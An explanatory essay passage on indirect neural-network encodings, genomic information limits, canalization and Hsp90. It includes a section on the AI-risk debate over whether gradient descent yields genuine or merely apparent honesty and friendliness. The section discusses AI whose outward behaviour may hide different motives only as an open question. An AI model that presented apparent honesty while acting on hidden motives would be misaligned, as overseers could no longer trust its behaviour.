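Attempts to scale up evolved networks have had mixed results. Merrild and colleagues evolved networks that store strings of bits in an external memory and repeat them. Some networks evolved with 9 bits at a time could handle 1,000 without further evolution. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) evolved CPPNs to connect the small, early nervous system of a simulated animal. When they used the same CPPNs to connect the larger nervous systems of later ages, in which the neurons' positions and timing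 had also changed, performance usually fell sharply.

### Regular and irregular tasks

*On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) measured this trade-off by varying the regularity of three tasks. The main control was a direct encoding with the same selection, crossover and number of neurons as HyperNEAT.

In the simplest task, a network had to match 81 target weights. The share of targets with one common value varied between versions of the task, and the rest were chosen at random. After 1,000 generations, HyperNEAT did better than the direct encoding when all the targets were equal, did as well when 90% were, and did worse in every less regular version. The direct encoding did equally well in every version. In the 90% version, HyperNEAT gave every weight the common value within a few generations, but then failed for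 hundreds of generations to correct the remaining eight or so.

That task suits a direct encoding because the best value for one weight does not depend on the others. The weights do depend on each other in the second task, where each of 49 inputs had to pass its signal to one particular output. This requires 49 positive weights and more than 2,300 zeros, and a correct connection may bring no benefit while wrong ones still drown out its signal. HyperNEAT did better than the direct encoding on every version of this 49-input task, even when the researchers assigned the outputs at random. Every input still needed one active connection and 48 inactive ones, so HyperNEAT could reuse that arrangement. Smaller grids repeat the arrangement fewer times, and on them HyperNEAT's advantage shrank and then became a disadvantage.

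The third task was to make a simulated four-legged robot travel as far as possible in six seconds. Its controller had 800 weights. Fitness depended only on distance, yet the best gait was regular in all 50 HyperNEAT runs with an unmodified robot. Typically all four legs moved in unison, or three moved together while the fourth moved the opposite way. Most of the robots with directly encoded controllers flailed, tripped and fell. To make the task less regular, the researchers added a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees to some of the 12 joints.

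| Joints with errors | HyperNEAT compared with direct encodings | Gain from finishing with a direct encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Better | 5% |
| 1 | Better | 10% |
| 4 | No clear advantage | 27% |
| 8 | Worse | 64% |
| 12 | Worse | 44% |

With HyperNEAT, 5.8% of mutated offspring had more than 20 times the fitness of their parents, compared with 0.35% or less under the direct encodings. These gains are less dramatic than they look, because fitness in this task rose exponentially with the square of the distance. HyperNEAT also produced more very harmful mutations.

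Some of the regularity came from the layout of the neurons. Clune and colleagues tried four orders for the legs along one coordinate axis. In 23 of the 25 gaits with one leg out of step, that leg had the highest coordinate, whichever leg it was. The outcome can therefore depend on the experimenter's choice of coordinates as well as on the encoding, and a different layout might have changed HyperNEAT's scores.

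### Finishing with direct changes

Irregular tasks may be harder for any method, which could also explain HyperNEAT's decline on them. The direct encodings also did worse as more joints had errors. To test whether HyperNEAT's bias toward regularity caused its decline, Clune and colleagues built a hybrid called HybrID. It evolves CPPNs for a number of generations, then copies the weights they generate into a direct genome and continues evolving those weights individually.

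The last column of the robot table shows the hybrid's gains over HyperNEAT alone, which were statistically significant with four or more faulty joints. The hybrid also beat the direct encodings at every level of regularity, so the first phase had found something that direct evolution did not find by itself. In the runs that were inspected, the second phase kept the overall pattern, and in one of them the only noticeable change was a single strong connection. This is good evidence that HyperNEAT did worse alone because it failed to make useful exceptions to the pattern, and not just because the tasks were hard.

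The hybrid helped most on problems that are mostly regular but contain some irregularities, and Helms and Clune argue in *Improving HybrID* that most real-world problems are like this. Clune and colleagues suggest that in animals, learning during life may serve the same purpose as the hybrid's second phase. Learning might also scale better, since directly encoding a brain-sized network would require an enormous genome.

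### Encodings that grow a network

Unlike HyperNEAT, developmental encodings usually don't assign coordinates to each neuron. In cellular encoding, which Frédéric Gruau developed in the early 1990s, the genome is a tree of instructions. A single cell starts at the top. When an instruction makes a cell divide, each daughter cell follows its own branch. Other instructions change connections or return a cell to the top of the tree, so the same structure forms again. Cells that reach the end of a branch become neurons.

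L-systems, which the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced in 1968 to describe growth, repeatedly replace symbols according to rules. Four rules are enough to model a growing filament of the bacterium *Anabaena catenula*, whose cell count goes from 1 to 2, 3, 5 and then 8. The same method can generate a table of connections. In Stuy and Weddington (2026), *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution*, each letter expands into four letters, and this repeats until they fill the 65,536 entries needed to connect 256 neurons. The same rules apply throughout the table, so about 100 letters and 64 weight values describe all of it. Changing one of the first four letters replaces a quarter of the table, while changing a weight value alters every entry that uses it.

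The networks controlled simulated animals that searched for food among barriers. Across eight runs of each encoding, the best animal after 1,000 generations collected an average of 3,802 units of food with the L-system and 1,388 when the genome listed every entry directly. Four of the eight directly encoded populations never reached 2,000. Stuy and Weddington then moved the four best populations of each kind to a maze, where the L-system animals collected 2,455 units and the directly encoded ones 422.

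To test whether the L-system populations did better only because their first networks were already regular, the researchers generated starting genotypes with the L-system, converted them to direct form, and evolved them directly from then on. These populations averaged 1,954, with a standard deviation of 1,178 across eight runs. That is not clearly better than the 1,388 of ordinary direct encoding and is far below the 3,802 of the L-system populations. Most of the advantage therefore came from continuing to evolve the L-system description. HybrID's success does not contradict this, because HybrID switches to a direct encoding only after evolution has found a useful pattern, whereas the control switched before evolution began.

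However, the experiment does not show that reuse was the reason. Mutation rates ranged from 0.5% to 2%, and the description of the algorithm implies that these rates apply to each gene. If so, a mutation altered hundreds of the 65,536 entries in a direct genome, but only one to three of the fewer than 200 symbols in an L-system genome. Direct encoding may have done badly partly because each mutation changed too much of the network. A control with a much lower mutation rate would test this.

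Other systems simulate development in more detail. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) uses a system called MorphoNAS, whose genome is 54 numbers that determine how chemical signals spread and inhibit each other, when a cell divides or becomes a neuron, and how its fibers grow. Development begins with one cell on a grid. In one example, that cell has grown into a network of 7 neurons and 13 connections by step 200. The genome has more numbers than this network has connections, so development does not compress anything in this case.

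Most random MorphoNAS genomes produce poor controllers. Medvid and colleagues grew networks from 50,000 of them and tested each network on balancing a pole for up to 500 time steps. About 95% averaged fewer than 200 steps. There is no matching figure for random directly encoded networks, so we can't tell from this failure rate whether development makes the search easier or harder.

They also let the grown networks change their weights during the task, using a rule that strengthened or weakened connections between neurons that were active together. This bears on the idea that learning can refine a network built by an indirect encoding. With the best settings for each network, controllers that had already averaged between 350 and 450 steps gained about 61 more, while weak ones gained about 2. Learning therefore helped little unless growth had already produced a workable network. The rule was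 also hard to tune, because any single setting used for all the networks lost at least 86% of the gain in the 350–450 group.

Neural developmental programs replace hand-designed chemistry with a small neural network. Each cell runs a copy of this network, which determines whether the cell divides and how it connects based on the states of the cell and its neighbors. Fehrman and colleagues point out that researchers usually test only the finished network, whereas an animal has to behave successfully while its brain is still growing.

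### What newer versions of HyperNEAT add

Fehrman and colleagues give HyperNEAT's CPPN the animal's age as an extra input, so that one CPPN can generate a different network for each age. They evolved CPPNs for average performance at several ages on two tasks, turning to follow moving stripes and swimming toward a light. Even with only three training ages, the animals generally performed well at the ages in between. This is only a partial model of development, because the CPPN supplies just the connections, while the experimenters prescribe when neurons appear and where they are.

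In the original method, one CPPN output determines both whether a connection exists and how strong it is, so a pattern of strong weights cannot easily have sharp gaps. Another addition, a link-expression output, lets the CPPN switch connections off independently of their weights. Merrild and colleagues combined it with a starting CPPN that favors connections between neurons with similar coordinates, which has also helped HyperNEAT evolve modular wiring. In their memory task, direct NEAT performed best with small numbers of bits. With 9 bits, only HyperNEAT with this starting CPPN found any solutions, so the indirect encoding was not enough by itself.

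ES-HyperNEAT also places the hidden neurons itself. It divides the space into smaller and smaller squares and puts neurons where the CPPN's output varies most. EMR-HyperNEAT evaluates a whole grid of candidate positions at once, which suits graphics processors better. HyperNEAT normally gives every neuron in the generated network the same activation function, the curve that turns a neuron's total input into its output. In *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) add a CPPN output that chooses this function for each neuron.

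Claret and colleagues tested 18 activation functions one at a time on parity, which asks whether an odd number of inputs is on. With four inputs, evolved networks of sine neurons solved it in all 30 runs, after about three generations on average. Nine functions that never reverse direction, including the widely used tanh and ReLU, failed in every run. The researchers prove that networks using these functions can represent parity if they have enough hidden neurons, but evolution did not find a solution. Gradient descent trained tanh networks to solve parity with up to eight inputs every time. However, this comparison changes both the update rule and the wiring, because evolution used sparse networks and gradient descent used a fixed, wide layer. When the evolved networks could include feedback connections, networks with the same kinds of functions solved four-input parity in 80% to 100% of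 runs.

In a follow-up, *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), the set of available functions starts with none that oscillate and changes during evolution. Adding and removing functions at random solved four-input parity in 65% of 60 runs, while a schedule that rotates every candidate through the set succeeded in 95%. In a further experiment, the CPPN also determined how each neuron combines its inputs. Nine runs then solved parity without any oscillating function, using neurons that take the largest or smallest input instead of the sum.

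## How much of a brain a genome can specify

The human genome is far too small to list the connections of a human brain, so it has to describe the wiring indirectly, much as a CPPN describes the weights of a larger network. It also does so before the animal has learned anything, so genes may be able to directly affect only some parts of an adult mind.

### The genome and a list of synapses

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador compares this capacity with the length of a list of the brain's synapses. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or about 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so the list would need

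10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base did nothing but specify connections.

The ratio depends on how the bits are counted. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse, which lowers it to about 17,000. A more economical list could ignore the order of each neuron's synapses, which would save about 8 of the 37 bits per synapse. Even the genome of the marbled lungfish, which has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, would be about 15,000 times too small.

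A genome does have room to specify every connection in a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

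For a human brain, the calculation rules out an explicit list of its connections, but not an exact description of a regular pattern. A rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbors specifies a grid of any size. Genes can give one type of neuron surface molecules that guide the fibers of another type, or specify a small circuit that repeats many times across the cortex. They can also specify a way of learning. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which is short even though the resulting network is intricate. Any detail of the adult brain that does not follow from such rules must come from experience or chance.

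Zador concludes that most animal behavior is innate, despite the genome's limited capacity. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species dig like their biological parents. The capacity limit applies only to the total number of bits, and a single behavior, such as a style of burrowing, may need very few.

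Genes often specify part of an ability, and learning supplies the rest. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, some cells in the hippocampus already fire when the pup is in particular places, so the tendency to map space is innate, but the content of the map depends on the surroundings. Zador explains the balance between innate and learned ability by natural selection. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If their adults perform equally well, selection favors the first species because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. Selection favors learning when it leads to a higher final level, as it does for a fruit-eater that has to find the groves in its own area.

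### A small network in place of a genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested how far a network can be compressed and still work before it has learned anything. Their "genome" is a small hypernetwork, the g-network, which generates the weights of a larger working network, the p-network. The procedure for recognizing handwritten digits is as follows:

1. Every neuron in the p-network gets a label of ten binary digits, which stand for the presence or absence of molecules on a cell's surface. The labels of the input neurons encode their positions in the image, while those of the hidden neurons are just serial numbers.
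2. The p-network starts with random weights, and gradient descent trains it briefly on 10,000 images.
3. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs a weight for the connection between them. Gradient descent trains it to reproduce the weights that the p-network has just learned.
4. The g-network is too small to reproduce them all exactly. Its approximations replace the p-network's weights, and the p-network goes back to training on images.

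After 500 rounds, the researchers test a p-network whose weights come straight from the g-network. They look for a g-network G that minimizes

J = E₀(G) + γ H(G)

where E₀ is the error of the p-network before any learning of its own, H is the complexity of the g-network, and γ sets the trade-off between them. In practice, they choose a size for the g-network and then reduce the error. The alternation matters because many different sets of weights can solve the same task, and most of them may not compress well. Going back and forth moves the p-network toward weights that both work and follow a pattern the g-network can express.

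| Task | Parameters in p-network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on both tasks. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the digit network's score to this level, so the g-network had captured which weight belongs where, not just the overall spread of values. The method also worked with reinforcement learning. From its first game of the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters played almost as well as a trained one, even after about 3,500-fold compression.

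On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level of performance but then improved along the same curve as a network trained to that level from random weights, so the head start did not make them learn faster.

Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would keep general features and discard details specific to one task. The evidence for this is mixed. When a g-network trained on digits supplied the initial weights for classifying pictures of clothing, the p-network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked much better. Weights from the g-network shortened training from about 20 passes through the data to one, as did a direct copy of the trained weights, which contains 92 times as many numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2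 passes and the direct copy after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. The early layers of an image network tend to detect features that many tasks share, so one would expect transfer to help there and hurt in the last layers.

The most suggestive result comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. Ordinary training often produced odd movements, such as tumbling or sliding along upside down, while the compressed networks generated by the g-network ran conventionally. When gravity increased by 50%, the compressed networks adapted within several hundred attempts, and the uncompressed ones took much longer because they first had to unlearn these movements. But the compression was only 4.9-fold, and the learning curves come from four training runs.

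These experiments show that a short description can produce a network that works from the start, but not that a genome could do the same for a human brain. Even 3,500-fold compression is about 170 times less than Zador's figure requires, and the ratio depends partly on how many unnecessary weights the original network had. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss in performance. The model also leaves out growth, since it calculates every weight in one step, as HyperNEAT does. However, in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a similar g-network to connect modules that they added one at a time.

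The model departs most from biology in how the g-network learns. Each round copies what the p-network has learned back into the "genome", as if parents could pass on acquired skills through their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the result resembles Darwinian evolution, because a behavior can gradually become innate if animals that learn it quickly leave more offspring. Their model uses gradient descent at both levels, so it cannot show how long selection would take to find such a genome.

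### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose a more general comparison to a variational autoencoder, a network with a narrow middle. Its first half, the encoder, compresses an image, such as a picture of a horse, into a few numbers called latent variables. Its second half, the decoder, turns those numbers back into an image. After training, the decoder can also produce images of horses that were not in the training data. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables, and development is the decoder.

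Mitchell and Cheney prefer the analogy of a variational autoencoder to that of a blueprint, because no part of the genome corresponds to a particular part of the body, and to that of a program, which suggests an explicit series of instructions. Their analogy also allows for chance, since one genotype can produce several phenotypes, just as a variational autoencoder produces a slightly different image of a horse each time.

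The analogy is weaker for the decoder, because an autoencoder's decoder is complete before decoding starts, whereas an embryo builds its own as it grows. The egg supplies the first proteins. Each new type of cell then has different proteins and different stretches of DNA accessible to those proteins, so the same genome has different effects in different cells. Much of the embryo's shape also comes from the physics of membranes, adhesion and tension, which genes can use without encoding it. Counting the bits in the genome therefore leaves out part of what makes a brain. But the physics is the same for cats and dogs, so it cannot by itself explain why they differ.

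A more serious problem is that an autoencoder's encoder computes a code from an image, but nothing in evolution takes a successful brain and computes the DNA that would rebuild it. Selection can only keep genomes whose organisms have survived and reproduced. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge that the analogy is limited in how the model is acquired, and Shuvaev's simulation differs from biology in the same respect.

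### Can genes attach values to learned concepts?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that even a genome with unlimited room might be unable to make people afraid of death by wiring the concept of death to fear. The essay begins with an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, but the engineer cannot write a program beforehand that reads the concept out of the network, because nobody knows which neurons will encode it or how.

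According to Turner, people learn the concept of death during life, probably in a cortex that starts out with random connections, so the concept has no predictable "neural address" to which genes could attach a circuit. The same would apply to thoughts about one's family, status or being cheated. Turner concludes that the genome specifies simpler things, such as the brain's overall architecture, learning rules and sources of reward, and that human values and biases emerge from these together with experience.

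Turner puts the choice as a trilemma, in which at least one statement must be true:

- The genome has solved the problem of locating learned concepts, and AI engineers could solve it too.
- The genome has solved it in a way that engineers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly address most of the interesting concepts and events in a human mind.

Turner favors the last. One alternative is that a concept such as "person" usually forms in about the same place relative to other concepts, so genes could attach a circuit there. Turner answers that the brains of people blind from birth have a very different functional layout, so a circuit attached in the usual place would miss their concept of a person, but they still care about other people. This is good evidence that such a circuit isn't necessary for that concern, but weaker evidence that sighted people lack one, because several mechanisms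 may produce the same concern and one may make up for the loss of another. One commenter also questioned whether a different physical layout would move the concept at all.

Turner first estimated a chance of under 4% that the genome can detect thoughts about other people in a way like this. After a discussion, he revised this to about 8% for the genome having access to several interesting mental events, and later to 3%. These are personal judgments, not estimates from data.

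### Detectors, rewards and proxies

Innate reactions to sights and smells are consistent with Turner's view. Mice react defensively to a shape that rapidly grows larger, as an approaching predator would, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. In each case, the signal enters through sensory cells whose positions genes can specify. Turner accepts that a circuit connected to the retina could detect cute faces and trigger a reward.

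Evolved reward circuits are harder to classify. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out random, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains genetically specified logic. Byrnes agrees that learned concepts begin as unlabeled patterns. Yet hearing from one acquaintance that another finds you attractive produces an innate social reaction, so the unlabeled pattern must somehow trigger the steering subsystem. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Turner infers from the same difficulty that evolution mostly worked around it, whereas Byrnes treats the connection as real and looks for the mechanism.

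Several readers of Turner's essay proposed mechanisms. One suggested what he called proxy matching, in which genes build a crude detector that responds to roughly the right thing early in life, and the brain uses its signal to pick out the learned concept that will later replace it. For example, a newly hatched chick follows any large, persistent, moving object nearby, which is nearly always its mother. Once it has learned to recognize her, it follows only her. As the proposal predicts, chicks can also imprint on the wrong object, such as a human or a glider. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can see directly, so no inaccessible concept is involved, and asked what the proxy could be for a thought like "someone is cheating me".

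Another objection is based on evolutionary history. Animals had circuits for regulating hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, including those from these older circuits, so the concepts it forms are tied to those circuits from the start. Imagining a dangerous person with a weapon can set off the older fear response. Turner conceded that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts.

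Another proposal was that genes might specify a concept by examples. They could store something like a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, strengthen the connection to whichever neuron responds most to them. They might specify death as what follows severe illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner thought such schemes possible but unlikely to work in practice. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner helped lead to the essay, added that children often have to be told that death is bad, and that anyone with other goals has reason to avoid dying anyway.

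Genetic evidence does not settle the matter either. *The heritability of human values* criticizes Turner and Pope's wider theory using behavior genetics, which studies how far genetic differences account for differences between people. But genes that made social approval more rewarding might lead people to care more about status without any gene having located the concept of status. A better test, which another reader suggested, would be to look for a gene that changes only how people think about seeking power. Finding one would suggest that genes can exert fine control over a learned concept, however indirectly, but it would be hard to show that the gene had no other effects.

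Turner's argument works well against a fixed connection from a gene-built circuit to a learned concept, but less well against a procedure that brings the concept to the circuit, as imprinting does. Turner and Pope accept that genes shape values through such indirect routes, so much of the remaining dispute is over what counts as "directly" specifying a value. How abstract a concept these routes can reach is an open empirical question.

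### What gradient descent can reach

Genes can act on a concept only through processes they set up before it forms, whereas training can change any of a network's weights afterwards. Gradient descent also doesn't require knowing where a concept is stored. If a network's concept of a tree affects an output that the loss measures, backpropagation computes gradients for the weights involved, wherever they are.

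This is close to what Pope means when he calls gradient descent "white-box" optimization. It gives more control over a system than a method that can only try variants and compare results, even if the person using it doesn't know how the system works.

However, an engineer still cannot write a loss that refers to the tree concept itself unless someone has found that concept in the network. A loss can reward correct answers to questions about trees, but if every tree in the training data is green, a network that responds to trees and one that responds to large green objects may have the same loss, and training then gives no reason to prefer the first. Unlike the genome, which cannot directly reach most learned concepts, gradient descent can reach all of them, but it does not distinguish the intended concept from others that give the same outputs.

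The identification-by-examples proposal also applies to trained networks, since an engineer can show a network pictures of trees and look for the neurons that respond. The reader who proposed it thought this probably works for many current networks, but doubted it would keep working for much more capable systems whose concepts might be unlike human ones.

### One difference, two conclusions

People on both sides of the debate about the dangers of AI appeal to the gap between a small genome and a large set of weights. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that natural selection favored simple solutions because it could add only a handful of bits per generation and had to fit everything into 750 megabytes. In their account, looking like a good friend helped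 our ancestors survive, and a simple way for genes to achieve that was to make people genuine friends. Genes could not encode a complete guide to lying, and people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe.

Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights after every batch of text, so it can store an enormous number of separate conversational patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it relies much less than evolution did on the shortcut of genuine honesty or friendship, and that the same outward behavior may come from different motives. They don't think a small genome is enough to produce kindness, since lions also have small genomes and kill the cubs of rivals. They think even an AI trained by gradient descent in a perfect copy of the human ancestral environment would probably not acquire human values.

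Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, draw the opposite conclusion. Selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing that an individual learns, so selection has only coarse control over motives. Like Byrnes and Pope, they consider gradient descent closer to learning within a lifetime, so they infer little about a network that people train directly from the unexpected goals that evolution produced. They point out that a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

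Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the history of evolution is a poor guide to training neural networks. Each generation of animals performs billions of steps of learning, nearly all of which are lost when it dies, while selection slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. Training a network does not regularly discard what the network has learned.

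The two sides are partly answering different questions. Barnett and colleagues are right that finer control should make behavior fit the training data more closely. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which internal motives produce that behavior, and a close fit doesn't settle that, as in the example of the green trees. The child in the lending example also learns with human reward circuits and social instincts, which a network doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a plausible explanation of why selection favored honesty, but no experiment in which a narrower bottleneck makes a system more honest. The HalfCheetah result slightly supports their general premise that a narrow bottleneck discourages odd solutions, though it concerns running rather than motives.

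That result also separates the update rule from the encoding, which their argument combines. Natural selection, as an update rule, gains only a few bits per generation, while the small genome is a feature of the encoding. Shuvaev and colleagues trained their networks by gradient descent and still passed the weights through a bottleneck, whereas evolution with a direct encoding has no such bottleneck. If a small description does favor simpler motives, engineers could in principle use one without giving up gradient descent.

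## Canalization and robustness to mutation and damage

Wild animals of one species look much more alike than animals of most mutant strains do, even though their genomes differ and they grow up in different conditions. In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Waddington explained this by proposing that development is buffered against these differences, which he called canalization. He pictured a developing cell as a marble rolling down a landscape of ridges and valleys, as Marques-Pita and Rocha (2013) recount in *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks*. Each valley leads to one stable outcome. A mutation or temperature change may push the marble up the side of its valley, but it rolls back unless the push carries it over a ridge.

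A directly trained network has no developmental stage in which the effects of a disturbance could fade, but it can still be robust. Its robustness relative to a grown network depends largely on whether the disturbance affects the genome, the developing system or the finished weights.

### Genetic assimilation

Waddington wanted to explain how a response to the environment could become hereditary without parents passing on acquired traits, according to *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*. In his best-known experiment, he gave fruit fly pupae a heat shock, and some of the adults lacked crossveins, the short veins that connect the long ones in the wing. He bred from these flies and repeated the heat shock and selection in each generation. The trait became more common, and eventually flies developed it without the heat shock. Waddington called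 this genetic assimilation. In another experiment, he exposed embryos to ether vapor, and some grew a structure like a second pair of wings. After fewer than 30 generations of selection, untreated flies had it too (*Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*).

A threshold is enough to explain such results. Suppose a fly loses its crossveins when a total exceeds 10. Each of many genetic variants adds 1 to the total, a heat shock adds 4, and every fly in the starting population carries between two and eight variants. Without heat, no fly's total exceeds 8, so all the wings look normal and there are no visible differences to select on. Heat creates no new variants, but it makes the flies that carry seven or eight lose their crossveins. Breeding from these flies makes the variants more common, and recombination brings more of them together, until some flies carry 11 or more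 and lose their crossveins at normal temperatures.

If this is right, the variants should already be present in the starting population. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* by repeating Waddington's design with a different trait, extra wing veins. They used four inbred lines, each with little genetic variation, and a mixed population made by crossing all four. In the mixed population, the trait began to persist without heat in the eighth generation. After further selection at normal temperatures, every fly had it. In a second run with stronger selection from the start, nearly all the heat-shocked flies had extra veins after three generations.

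Of the inbred lines, one assimilated the trait in a weaker form, one never assimilated it, and two died out after three generations of heat shocks. The researchers sequenced the mixed population and found changes in many parts of the genome. Reducing the activity of several candidate genes in the wings produced extra veins in similar places, though no single gene had as strong an effect as selection. Sabarís and colleagues conclude that selection acted mainly on variants already present, rather than on mutations or other heritable changes caused by the heat.

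As a control, they also selected for extra veins in flies that never received a heat shock, and the trait evolved in those flies too. This complicates the usual account, because some of the variation was visible at normal temperatures and could be selected without heat.

### Hsp90 and hidden variation

In the inbred line that assimilated the trait, one of the less active genes was *Hsp83*. It codes for the fruit fly's version of Hsp90, a chaperone protein that helps other proteins fold correctly. Hsp90 interacts directly or indirectly with about a tenth of a cell's proteins, including many that regulate development (*HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*).

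In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported on laboratory strains of flies that had too little Hsp90 because one of their two copies of *Hsp83* was defective. A small proportion of these flies had abnormalities in one of several body parts, such as deformed eyes or wings. After several generations of selection for an abnormality, nearly all the flies had it, even when the researchers restored normal Hsp90 activity. *Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance* recounts that a drug that blocks Hsp90 had similar effects.

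Different strains developed different abnormalities when they lacked Hsp90, so the kind of defect depended on the other genes in each strain. Rutherford and Lindquist proposed that Hsp90 normally hides the effects of many variants, which accumulate because selection cannot act on them. Stress damages proteins and leaves less Hsp90 available to hide these variants, so their effects appear. They called Hsp90 a capacitor, after the electrical component that stores and releases charge.

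Some parts of this proposal have better evidence than others. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* distinguishes the narrow claim that Hsp90 contributes to robustness from the broader claim that it also promotes adaptation by releasing variation when conditions change. One objection to the broader claim is that large deformities are bound to be harmful. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, selected six closely related lines of flies for or against a deformed eye. The lines came to differ up to 120-fold in how often the deformity appeared, but not measurably in viability, lifespan or competitive fitness. The genes behind such a trait therefore need not have harmful side effects, at least in a laboratory, though this doesn't show that the deformed eye would ever be useful.

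Hsp90 also protects against only some kinds of disturbance. Rutherford later found that it protects bristle number and wing veins in flies against changes in the external environment but does not reduce small differences between a fly's left and right sides. Those differences mostly reflect chance events in development, since the two sides share the same genes and nearly the same surroundings. De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003) review this result in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* and conclude that no single mechanism is likely to protect against every kind of disturbance.

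The experiment also does not show that Hsp90 evolved to hide variation, because removing almost any part that many processes depend on could make development less reliable. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* contrasts explanations based on particular buffering genes with explanations in which canalization is an inherent property of how genes interact. Researchers can test the second kind of explanation with models of gene networks.

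### A network that has to settle

Andreas Wagner, in *Does Evolutionary Plasticity Evolve?* (1996), simulated a set of genes that switch each other on and off. After long selection for one pattern of gene activity, far fewer mutations changed the pattern. Siegal and Bergman, in *Waddington's canalization revisited* (2002), asked whether this robustness required selection for a particular pattern.

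The genotype in their model is a table of numbers, W, in which w_ij is the effect of gene j on gene i. Positive numbers activate and negative ones repress. The activity s_i of each gene ranges from −1 to 1, and development consists of repeating one update:

s_i(t + 1) = f(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t))

The function f is an S-shaped curve steep enough to act almost as a switch, so a gene turns fully on when its total input is positive and fully off when it is negative. The phenotype is the pattern of activity once it stops changing. The simulation runs as follows:

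1. The program draws random networks of ten genes until it finds one that settles. It makes 500 copies of this network, and the pattern that the network settles into becomes the optimum.
2. Pairs of parents produce offspring. Each row of an offspring's table comes from one parent or the other, and about one offspring in ten receives a mutation, which replaces one number with a new random one.
3. Each offspring develops for up to 100 updates. Any that has not settled by then dies.
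4. An offspring that settles survives with probability e^(−D/σ), where D is the distance of its pattern from the optimum. A smaller σ means stricter selection.

Siegal and Bergman measured sensitivity to mutation by changing one number in a network's table and comparing the new pattern with the old one. Under strict selection, sensitivity fell sharply within a few generations, and the networks also settled faster. Sensitivity fell about as quickly under weaker selection. They then removed step 4, so that any pattern was acceptable as long as the network settled. Sensitivity still fell, even though the patterns drifted far from the original.

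Even without step 4, parents whose offspring usually settle leave more descendants. To remove this advantage as well, Siegal and Bergman let every pair of parents keep producing offspring until one settled. The networks still became more robust, especially those with many connections. In networks with three quarters of the possible connections, the share of mutations that left a network able to settle rose from 73% to 95% over 400 generations.

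A small calculation suggests why settling and robustness go together. Suppose two active genes, each with activity 1, regulate a third, which is on when their total effect is positive. In one network their effects are 1.2 and 0.8, for a total of 2.0. In another they are 0.9 and −0.6, for a total of 0.3, so the third gene is on in both networks. If a mutation lowers the first effect by 0.5, the totals become 1.5 and −0.2, and the gene switches off only in the second network. The same happens if the first regulator's activity falls by half, which makes the totals 1.4 and −0.15. A wide margin between the total and zero protects against both mutations and fluctuations during development. Networks with wide margins probably also settle more reliably, since a brief fluctuation is less likely to set off further switching.

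### Selected for, or a by-product?

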